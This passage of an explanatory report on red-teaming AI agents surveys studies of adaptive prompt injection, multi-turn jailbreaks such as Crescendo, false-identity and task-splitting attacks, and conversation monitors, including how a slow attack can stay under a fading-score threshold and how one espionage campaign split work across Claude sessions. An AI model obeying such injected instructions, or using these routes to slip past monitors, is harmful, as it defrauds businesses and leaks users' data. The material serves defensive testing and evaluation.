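The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded, but they are still small. An attacker doesn't need to be unusually rich or patient to try 46 gift notes.

The other five defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in tool output, rose from 2% with the static attack to 96% with the adapted one. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's sequence of actions before it reads any outside content, because in most of their scenarios no wording of the attack could have succeeded against them.

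### One text for many requests, or one for each

CAISI's red teamers had to write attacks that would work on requests they hadn't seen, while Nasr and colleagues searched for text that worked on the specific case being tested. The two tests apply to different kinds of attacker. Someone who hides a command in a gift note can't know what the recipient will ask the support agent, so the note has to work on many requests. A customer who types directly to the agent controls the whole request and needs only one that works.

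*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates adaptive testing for an attacker who plants text for strangers to find. An LLM writes an injection, and the program counts how many user requests it hijacks. The LLM sees this count but not the replies, tool calls, detector scores or which defence is running. It has six rounds to improve on a starting set of published attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against DataFilter, a model that deletes injected instructions, from 12.6% to 33.4%.

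Much of this success came from text that didn't look like a command. In one banking case, PIGuard removed almost all of the standard attack from a bill. The adapted version read like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A detector that looks for instructions will find little to flag when the user has already told the agent to act on whatever the document contains.

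The choice of user requests therefore also affects the result. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user left open. With PIGuard in place, the adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. There were only 24 cases of the second kind, but the same ordering appeared with most of the prompts and filters they tested. The shop's held-out requests should therefore include vague ones, such as asking the agent to sort out whatever the note on an order mentions.

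### Adding human testers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, but they didn't know which defences were running. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Between them, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

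The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, because it had a single run, while people were credited with breaking a scenario if any one of its participants, sometimes hundreds of them, succeeded. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. A team that can use only one method at first would probably do well to choose the search, since it is easy to repeat, and then give people the cases it couldn't break.

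The competition also shows that attack success rates depend heavily on whether they count submissions or broken challenges. In one challenge, where MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, but competitors still broke the challenge. Similarly, a customer who wants an unearned refund can try another note when one fails.

In a larger public competition, more than 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models, in settings that included coding agents and agents that operate a computer. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, the differences between models are more informative than the fact that every model was successfully attacked. Participants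 found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and more capable models weren't consistently more secure.

After the competition, the organisers' research partners tried attacks written for one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse didn't hold. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat a robust model are therefore the best starting material for testers. A shop using a weaker model can also be vulnerable to attacks developed against other models.

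### Reporting by goal and by budget

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues started from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites. They sampled 1,024 tasks and ran each against seven agents, first with the injection in its original wording. After each failed attempt, one LLM inferred the cause from the agent's behaviour and another rewrote the injection, up to a total of 64 attempts. The second LLM could change the injection's wording, format and position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

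The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The table also splits the adapted results by whether the goal requires only a changed answer or requires the agent to change something, for instance by sending a message.

| Agent's model | Original wording | Adapted, changed answer | Adapted, changed state | Adapted, all goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
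| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Ranking these agents by their resistance to replayed injections would have been misleading. Kimi K2 tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 for second-best under replay but came last once the attacks could adapt. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to adapted attacks, even though replayed injections succeeded less often against three of the other agents.

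The results also vary with the goal of the attack. An agent built on Sonnet 5 might be tolerable for issuing refunds, where the comparable rate is 7.90%, but a poor choice for handling private data, which can leak in an answer. The overall figure of 30.66% is not a good estimate of either risk. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appear only in its other tests, so these results may not apply to them.

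Test reports should also give the attack success rate at several attempt limits. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate was 4.00% on the first attempt, 78.91% within eight attempts and 93.55% within 64. With a detector in front of the agent, the rates were 1.37%, 60.35% and 84.18%. In both cases, most of the increase came within the first eight attempts. If a report gave only the rates at 64 attempts, readers would think the detector had made little difference, although it lowered the success rate by almost 19 points at eight.

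The shop's testers combine both kinds of breakdown. They set aside eight of their 20 customer requests and let the informed attacker develop gift notes on the other 12. The best note for each goal then gets one attempt on each held-out request, followed by up to 49 revisions. Two of the six goals give these results:

| Attacker's goal | Succeeded at first attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
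| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund outside the policy | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Details of a stranger's order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The same agent passed all 360 indirect catalogue cases. Eight requests are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in eight is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 53%. But the developers can still tell that they have a problem, and they now have working attacks to test a fix against.

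### Why PIGuard scored 71% in one study and 28.0% in another

Two studies in this section tested PIGuard with adapted attacks on AgentDojo. The highest success rates in their main results were 71% and 28.0%, and both figures are correct.

| | Nasr and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
| Success with no defence | 100% | 52.4% |
| Success with PIGuard | 71% | 28.0% |
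| Budget | Up to 800 attempts per case | Six rounds per injection target |
| Feedback | Agent's output, PIGuard's score and verdict | Number of successes |
| Each text must work on | One case | Every request that reads the same content |
| Environments | Slack, Travel, Workspace | Banking, Slack, Travel |

Much of the gap existed without PIGuard, because the two attacks differed greatly in strength against an undefended agent. PIGuard cut the success rate by 29% in one study and 47% in the other, relative to no defence. The agent's model also matters. With PIGuard running, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates of 49% to 64% on three other models, while AutoDojo's rates on its other four ranged from 0.8% to 10.5%. The studies share no models, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the model from that of the attack.

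Ma and colleagues varied some of the other factors on the GPT-4o-mini agent. Doubling the rounds from six to 12 raised the attack success rate only to 30.8%. Giving the attacking LLM PIGuard's scores and the reason each attempt had failed lowered it to 23.4%. They think the LLM's text became too focused on getting past the detector and no longer influenced the agent. So more rounds or more feedback would not by themselves bring AutoDojo's search up to 71%. Showing the LLM the result for each user request separately did help in the Travel environment, where success rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

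To learn how PIGuard would perform in the shop, a tester can compare the shop's own agent with and without PIGuard under the same attack. Neither number in the table can be used for this.

### Attackers who get less feedback

Real attackers rarely have the advantages available in these searches. An attacker who writes a malicious web page doesn't see the agent's reasoning. Chen and colleagues reset the agent's environment to the same state before every attempt, which no outsider can do to a live system, and several failures in a row may attract attention. The 95.41% figure for Kimi K2 is therefore not a forecast of how often attacks on it succeed in practice.

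The evidence suggests that the attacker's resources make a large difference, at least on stronger models. With no defence in place, AutoDojo, using six rounds and success counts, had a success rate of only 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues, with 64 attempts and an analysis of each failure, reached 78.81% against the same model. The difference in tasks must account for some of the gap, but their rate was still 59.45% on goals that changed something.

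However, attackers who lack feedback can build an imitation of the shop's agent on the same commercial model and practise on it as often as they like without the shop noticing. CAISI's results on other environments and the transfer of attacks between models suggest that some of what they learn would carry over to the real agent. A customer who types directly to the agent doesn't need an imitation, because the agent's replies provide feedback.

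Testing with both attackers is useful because the results inform different decisions. The outsider's results give a better estimate of how often the shop will lose money this year. The informed attacker's results show whether a defence is strong enough to justify giving the agent more power, such as a higher refund limit. That decision may stay in place for years, while attackers learn more about the system and get better tools.

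### What replayed attacks from live websites measure

Attacks collected in the wild have an advantage over those that testers invent because someone really used them. Of the 38,675 injections in *BrowseSafe++*, 32,187 came from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Testers can replay these to estimate how an agent would cope with attacks already on the web. The low success rates for attacks in their original wording are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that most of these attackers hadn't tuned their text to the agents in the study. Even so, at a 4% success rate, one in 25 poisoned pages succeeds, and a popular browser agent reads a great many pages.

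The estimate misses injections subtle enough to escape both an injection classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, and these are the ones most likely to work. Chen and colleagues took their candidate pages only from those that the classifier had flagged or that matched the list. Three LLMs then each voted twice on every candidate, and a page stayed in only if it received at least four of the six votes. This removed about 95% of the candidates, most of them presumably harmless.

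Chen and colleagues classified each injection by its type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of the three by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, with new ones in every quarter. A team can also use the injections' dates to tune a detector on attacks from before a chosen date and test it on later ones. This shows how quickly the detector goes out of date, which a random split of the same data would not reveal.

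### Training defences with automated attackers

Developers can run the attack loop themselves and train the model on the attacks it finds. How well the training works then depends on how varied those attacks are. MetaSecAlign's training didn't protect it from the attack search run by Nasr and colleagues. They compare this result to earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise, and searching for new attacks throughout training worked better.

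An automated attacker won't necessarily produce varied attacks, because it tends to repeat a trick that works. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, gave their attacking model an extra reward for strategies unlike its earlier ones. They then trained the defended model on the attacks that had succeeded. Before each action, the defended model has to reason about whether the action follows from the user's request, so it relies less on recognising what an injection looks like. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

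In their comparison with older defences on Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this increase may reflect easier cases, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save compute, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on attacks it generates itself. A frozen copy of the model generates a task, completes it with tools, and then writes injections to hide in the tools' output. A second copy trains on the same task, with the injections present about half the time, and learns to predict the same next tokens that the frozen copy predicted without the injections. The training aims to make the model behave as though the injection weren't there but still follow legitimate directions in tool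 output, such as a request to enter a confirmation code. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate against Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed hardly changed.

Dhouib and colleagues limit their threat model to static attacks, whose text is chosen independently of the defended model. They also describe RAISED as one layer of protection, not a substitute for access control or for tools with minimal privileges. The restriction to static attacks matters because such attacks also succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo, before an adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. RAISED may well resist adaptive attacks better, since it trains the model differently, but the 1.0% success rate under static attacks doesn't show whether it does.

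### When the search finds nothing

If an adaptive attack fails, the testers can say only that an attacker with that knowledge, that feedback and that many attempts didn't find a way in. As with a clean catalogue run, this doesn't prove that no way in exists.

A search for adapted attacks can miss existing attacks that work. AutoDojo's adapted injections succeeded in 34.7% of cases against an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 50.4%. To measure what adaptation adds, Ma and colleagues had required every adapted text to differ from the published attacks that the search started from. A real attacker would use whichever worked better. Testers should therefore try both, and count a case as broken if either a catalogued attack or an adapted one succeeds.

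If the search fails to find a working attack, the shop can learn more by running the same search with the defence switched off. If the search then succeeds, the defence has at least stopped an attack that was capable of working. If it fails again, the test provides almost no evidence about the defence, because the attacker may have been too weak, the goal may have been impossible, or the model may have resisted without help. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed AgentDojo's standard attack in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have looked excellent, even if it did nothing.

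It also helps to record how the search failed. If it was still finding better candidates when the budget ran out, the testers should extend the budget before drawing conclusions. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but they suspect that several independent runs would have found more than a single long run did. People who haven't seen the failed attempts may also try something the program never would.

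The automated searches on agents described here all placed their attacks in content that the agent read while carrying out a single request. A customer chatting with the support agent can spread an attack over a whole conversation, and a search limited to single requests can't find such attacks, however many attempts it makes.

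## Testing manipulation over many turns

Someone chatting with the support agent can send many messages and choose each one after reading the last reply. In multi-turn manipulation, an attacker steers the model towards a forbidden result over several messages, each of which may look harmless. This often works better than a single prompt. Researchers disagree about why, which matters to the shop because each explanation calls for a different defence.

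### Four meanings of "multi-turn"

Some attackers build on the model's earlier replies. In Crescendo, the best-known attack of this type, the attacker starts with innocent requests, then gradually narrows the topic while referring back to the model's answers. The model computes each reply from the whole conversation, so its earlier concessions become part of the input. A customer might get the support agent to agree that people whose parcels arrive late deserve sympathy, then ask for money several messages later.

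Some multi-turn attacks split a goal into parts that look harmless. A customer who wants £200 that the shop doesn't owe could ask for ten small refunds, each of which the policy seems to allow. A test that scores each message separately may miss this.

An attacker who gives a false identity may not need to escalate. If a customer claims to be a regional manager and the agent believes it, later requests look legitimate. The claim may take only one message, but the attacker can rely on it for the rest of the chat.

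The attacker may also repeat a refused request, since LLM output varies and a request that the agent refuses four times may succeed on the fifth. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) contrasts Crescendo's gradual escalation with PAIR, a program in which a second model rewrites a failed prompt until it works, typically within about 20 queries. PAIR needs many exchanges, but each one is a fresh attempt at the same request.

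Real attacks mix these methods. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 signs of manipulation in a conversation, including claims of authority, task splitting, gradual escalation and exploiting an earlier refusal. A defence against one method may not stop another. Clearing the agent's memory stops an attacker from building on its replies but doesn't prevent retries. Checking a manager's login defeats the false identity but not the ten small refunds, which only a running total will catch.

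### When the attack is a plausible lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through pretexts and false trust. Early injections could be as simple as a command to AI agents written into a Wikipedia article. As models became better at ignoring such commands, attackers began to give a believable reason for the action they wanted.

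OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, and it said the reader's AI assistant was authorised to process employee records. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about new employees.

Many companies filter the text that reaches an agent, classifying it as malicious or ordinary. OpenAI reports that these filters don't usually catch such attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. For example, an honest customer and a fraudster could tell the support agent in exactly the same words that a refund never arrived. Telling them apart takes information from outside the message, such as the payment record, so a classifier that reads only the message can't do it.

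OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds. The employer trains the worker to follow rules but still expects some customers to fool them, so other systems cap what the worker can pay out. Developers should likewise limit the damage that a deceived agent can do, as OpenAI does with a check on the links that ChatGPT opens. The model's own resistance still helps. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attempts to make ChatGPT leak information failed because the model refused.

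The lie-detection argument also suggests a better kind of test case. The shop's testers can write one message and run it twice, once with a payment record that supports the customer's claim and once with a record that contradicts it. The agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second. An agent that refuses both has learned to distrust the wording of the message, and it will refuse honest customers who write something similar.

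### Why fixed scripts fail

A catalogue can store a conversation as a list of customer messages to send in order, but a later message only makes sense after certain replies to the one before it. If the next scripted message thanks the agent for agreeing when the agent has asked for an order number, the rest of the run tests very little, but the scanner will still record a pass.

Stored scripts can cover only a small fraction of possible multi-turn attacks. Suppose an attacker has 20 possible moves at each turn, such as claiming authority, narrowing the question or changing the subject. Over ten turns, that gives 20^10, or about 10^13, possible paths. Testing one per second would take more than 300,000 years, even ignoring differences in wording. Most of these paths are hopeless and don't need testing, but a tester has to read each reply to know which ones are promising. The test therefore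 needs a human or automated attacker who chooses each message based on the previous replies.

### Human attackers in conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red teamers attack four defences through a chat window, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each and without seeing one another's attempts. They succeeded on more than 70% of the requests, whereas the reported success rates of automated, single-turn attacks against the same defences were below 10%.

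On the three defences that Li and colleagues could also attack automatically, human red teamers had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than six automated attacks combined. Their successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. The automated results also gave a misleading ranking. Cygnet, a closed defence, had resisted automated attacks better than a related open one, but the red teamers broke Cygnet more often.

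More than 91% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. This doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the success, because the comparison also replaced programs with people who had time to experiment. Li and colleagues urge caution for this reason and suggest that later studies limit human testers to one turn. Another early comparison, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), ran each prompt only once, so chance may explain part of the difference it found between single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

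### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
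| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

A buyer who looked only at single-turn rates would think Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally safe, and would reject Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates exceeded 15 points for eight models. Conley and Chang recommend reviewing any such model by hand before deployment.

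The difference column doesn't measure the effect of extra turns, as the Nova results show. An attacker with several messages can send the best single prompt first, so more turns can't reduce what a capable attacker achieves. The multi-turn rate can only be lower if the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty or in what they ask for. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal, and deliberately included many prompts known to succeed.

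The shop can't estimate its own risk from the table. The rates are per attack, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher. The tests also used bare models, without the system prompts, filters or tools that a product would add.

The study is more useful for planning tests. Averaged over all models, the five families of multi-turn attack had similar success rates, from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role play. But within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Testers should try several strategies on their own model and report the results for each one separately. They should also repeat the tests when a setting changes, since turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by almost 45 points.

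### Attackers who remember, defenders who don't

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) isolates the attacker's ability to learn from replies. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as drafting answers to support tickets or reviewing expense claims. An attacking LLM gets up to 15 rounds, and in each round it sees its earlier attempts and the replies. The defending model starts every round in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, so any increase in success after the first round has to come from the attacker's adaptation or from repeated tries.

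They ran 945 of these contests, with three models playing both roles. After one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15, the rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and were still rising.

A further experiment tested whether the attacker succeeded by learning from earlier replies or simply by trying many times. On three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same 15 attempts but no history succeeded in none. The attacker therefore needed the replies in these scenarios, though repeated attempts without history may work better on easier targets.

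Giving the defender a memory of the conversation reduced the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when the attacker's instructions stayed the same. The rate fell further, to 14.8%, when Jain and colleagues rewrote those instructions to suit a continuing conversation. Earlier refusals presumably make another refusal more likely, which is the opposite of the effect Crescendo exploits. An attacker whose conversation is going badly would therefore benefit from starting a new chat.

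False authority was a separate weakness. In one scenario, the defender summarised reviews of a research paper, and the attacker wrote the paper's rebuttal, which could include a forged change to a reviewer's score. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, this worked in 47 of 60 contests against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus itself. A separate experiment across all three models added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the original material over later contradictions. This cut successful attacks in the scenario from 13 of 45 contests to none. The paragraph had no effect in a scenario about leaking another user's password, where attackers succeeded in 18 of 45 contests with or without it.

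Jain and colleagues also replayed the attacker's messages from 62 successful contests. The replays succeeded 67.2% of the time against the same model but only 11.8% of the time against the other two. Recorded attacks are therefore reasonable regression tests for the same model but poor tests of its replacement. Since about a third of the replays failed even against the unchanged model, one failed replay doesn't show that a fix works.

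The contests involved no real tools, and a program checked the defender's output to determine whether an attack succeeded. In the support-ticket scenario, for example, attackers won if a specific referral code appeared in any drafted reply, even a reply to the attacker. They won 30 of 45 contests this way, but that count is a poor measure of harm to other customers.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

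Multi-turn attacks may not depend on context accumulated over a conversation. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) reformatted each of the successful human conversations published by Li and colleagues as a single structured prompt. These prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

Ha and colleagues show that multi-turn attacks can be repackaged as single prompts, so a cap on the number of turns won't reliably stop an attacker who already has a working conversation. But the single prompt still contains much of the material from the conversation, and somebody first had to find that material by talking to a model. The new format also helped, because lists and code-like structures seem to hide harmful requests from safety checks. The results therefore don't show that context is irrelevant.

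*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) tested the role of context more directly. The researchers took successful conversations from two automated attacks, deleted messages from the beginning, and sent the attacker's remaining messages unchanged in a new chat, where the model wrote fresh replies. For each conversation, they looked for the fewest final messages that still produced the same result. More than half of the two-turn attacks needed only the last message. Longer attacks needed about half of their messages on average, so a typical five-turn attack still depended on two or three.

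Old context can even hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues gave attacks that had failed after five turns another five. With X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans and revises whole conversations, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0% if the attack continued in the same conversation, and to 33.9% if it restarted from a shortened version of its best moment. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that memory can protect a defender.

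Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the replies to the deleted messages to discover the later messages. Their method also tries endings of several lengths, and each is another chance to succeed, so some endings may have worked partly through luck.

*MultiBreak* (2026) provides evidence that conversational context helps attacks succeed. It compared single prompts with conversations that pursued the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt each, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased. Messages that looked harmless alone became effective attacks as part of a dialogue. However, a different program wrote the single prompts, so some of the difference may come from the quality of the writing.

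### How much is just trying again

Multi-turn attacks often get more attempts than the single-turn attacks they replace, and some get more than others. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran five published multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. Each attack had originally used its own budget and its own judge. In the equal version, every attack got at most ten interactions with the model, and a success counted only if three judges agreed. These are the results against GPT-5, counted by harmful requests:

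| Attack | Own budget and judge | Equal budget, three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

The attack that had looked weakest came second, ahead of the two that had looked strongest. Those two dropped for different reasons. Limiting the budget alone cut X-Teaming's success rate from 56.6% to 31.8%, while most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent success disappeared only under the stricter judging.

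Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, which plans a different strategy for each conversation, with repeated runs of Crescendo, which uses a single strategy. Crescendo's conversations differed only by chance, yet the two methods had similar success rates. Much of the apparent benefit of planning may therefore come from making many attempts. But Crescendo's success rate barely fell when its budget shrank, so retries can't explain all of its success.

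None of this work compares a conversation with the same number of single-turn retries. The memory experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest, and in it retries in new sessions worked better than continuing the conversation. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that which method works better depends on the task and the model, but that multi-turn searches always uncovered some new failures in later turns. Testers looking for vulnerabilities should use both methods, but they need to separate the results if they want to know what to fix.

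### A test that separates the explanations

The shop's testers pick one goal, a refund outside the policy, and use one LLM as the attacker in every run. Each run is limited to 20 messages, sent as one conversation or as 20 separate attempts. The testers vary whether the agent retains earlier messages and whether the attacker receives the agent's replies. When the agent should not retain messages, code also resets the order database and refund ledger to their original state after each message, since a note left on an order would act as memory.

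| Condition | Agent remembers | Attacker sees replies | Runs with an unearned refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind retries | No | No | 3 of 60 |
| Informed retries | No | Yes | 12 of 60 |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes | 27 of 60 |

The increase from 3 to 12 comes from the attacker's learning, and the increase from 12 to 27 from context that builds up in the chat. Both are larger than chance would usually produce with 60 runs. If the last figure had been lower than 12, that would have meant the agent's memory was protecting it, and the developers would need to worry more about customers who keep opening new chats.

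The testers then replay each of the 27 successful conversations in new chats, five times with all of the customer's messages and five times with only the last one. They need the full replay as a control because the agent's replies will differ from the originals, and some attacks will fail for that reason alone. If the last message works by itself about as often as the full sequence does, the testers can add it to the catalogue as a single-turn case. If it works only after the earlier messages, a filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to be enough.

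To test whether a false identity led to the refunds, developers delete the customer's claim to be a manager and replay the rest of the conversation. If the refunds stop, they should have code check the claim against the customer's login, which messages in the chat can't change.

When an attacker splits a forbidden request across several turns, testers have to score the whole conversation. Ten permitted refunds can add up to a forbidden amount, so the testers' code has to read the ledger at the end of each conversation and compare the total with what the policy allows. Attackers can also extract information in parts. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may refuse the final request after its earlier replies have supplied much of the answer, so a judge that reads only the last reply would record a pass. For the support agent, the scorer should collect everything the agent revealed about a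 stranger's order and check it as a whole.

The report should count conversations rather than messages, because an unearned refund costs the shop the same however many messages led up to it. It should also state how many messages each successful attack took.

### Monitoring messages or whole conversations

The same choice of unit arises when a detector monitors a live agent's chats. It can score each message separately and flag the conversation if any message looks malicious, or it can read the whole conversation at once. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares both methods on 2,400 conversations.

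Scoring each message separately is simple, but false alarms accumulate over a conversation. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per message and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.05% per message. Customers with complicated problems have the longest chats, so they would get the most false alarms. The detector would also miss attacks in which each message is harmless on its own.

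Combining the message scores into one number helps only if the formula is right. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that an average isn't sufficient. One reason is that an attacker can lower the average by adding harmless messages. *HRGuard* (2026), a monitor for conversations that manipulate relationships, tracks both the latest message's score and a running total that fades over time. Once either passes its threshold, the system refuses for the rest of the conversation.

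A fading total can also miss slow attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the total keeps 80% of its value at each turn and every message adds one point. The total will approach five but never exceed it, so HRGuard's default threshold of six would never trigger. At any fixed rate of fading, an attacker who goes slowly enough can continue indefinitely. Without fading, though, the total would eventually flag every customer who sends many messages.

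Other monitors read the conversation itself. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that summarises each turn, then looks for patterns across turns. On 14,038 conversations it scored 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-alarm rate.

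Miah and colleagues trained the defended model to monitor the conversation itself. Before each reply, it lists signs of manipulation so far, rates how plausible an innocent and a hostile reading are, and decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse. Across seven multi-turn attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best alternative. In tests, the model still complied with 93.3% of harmless requests about sensitive topics. Explicitly considering the innocent reading probably helps reduce false alarms.

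In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replaced separate checks on input and output with a classifier that reads the model's reply in the context of the conversation. Attackers had got past the separate checks by scattering a request across harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one, a little under half as many per query. At the old rate they would have expected about four, so the difference could easily be luck, but a cheaper system that also read replies in context had five in 569,000, which makes luck less likely. The first version of the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the separate checks, though later ones were much cheaper.

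Differences in conversation length can distort tests of conversation monitors. *PsychoPass* (2026) uses 7,525 Crescendo attacks, each of which stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns. Every failed attack therefore lasted exactly eight turns, while the successful ones lasted 3.3 on average. A monitor could separate the two almost perfectly by counting turns, without learning to recognise manipulation. Testers can avoid this by comparing conversations of equal length, for instance by cutting them all off after the third message.

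Testing a monitor on shortened conversations also shows how early it reacts. A monitor that flags the support agent's chat after the refund has gone out helps the fraud team but doesn't stop the payment. Early warnings are harder to get right. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) points out that the monitor has to infer the user's intent from the dialogue alone, and that intervening too readily makes the assistant less useful. The harmless half of the test set should therefore include angry customers, long disputes and people who are owed several refunds.

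### An attack spread over many sessions

A real case shows that even a whole conversation can be too small a unit to test. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

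The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It also tracked progress and collected results across sessions, so no single conversation contained the whole plan.

Anthropic says the operation's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. The company's investigators then spent ten days determining its full extent and banning accounts as they found them. This is one case, described by the company whose product the attackers used, and it can't show how many similar operations go unnoticed. But a monitor that assessed each conversation perfectly and kept no record of earlier ones could have missed this operation.

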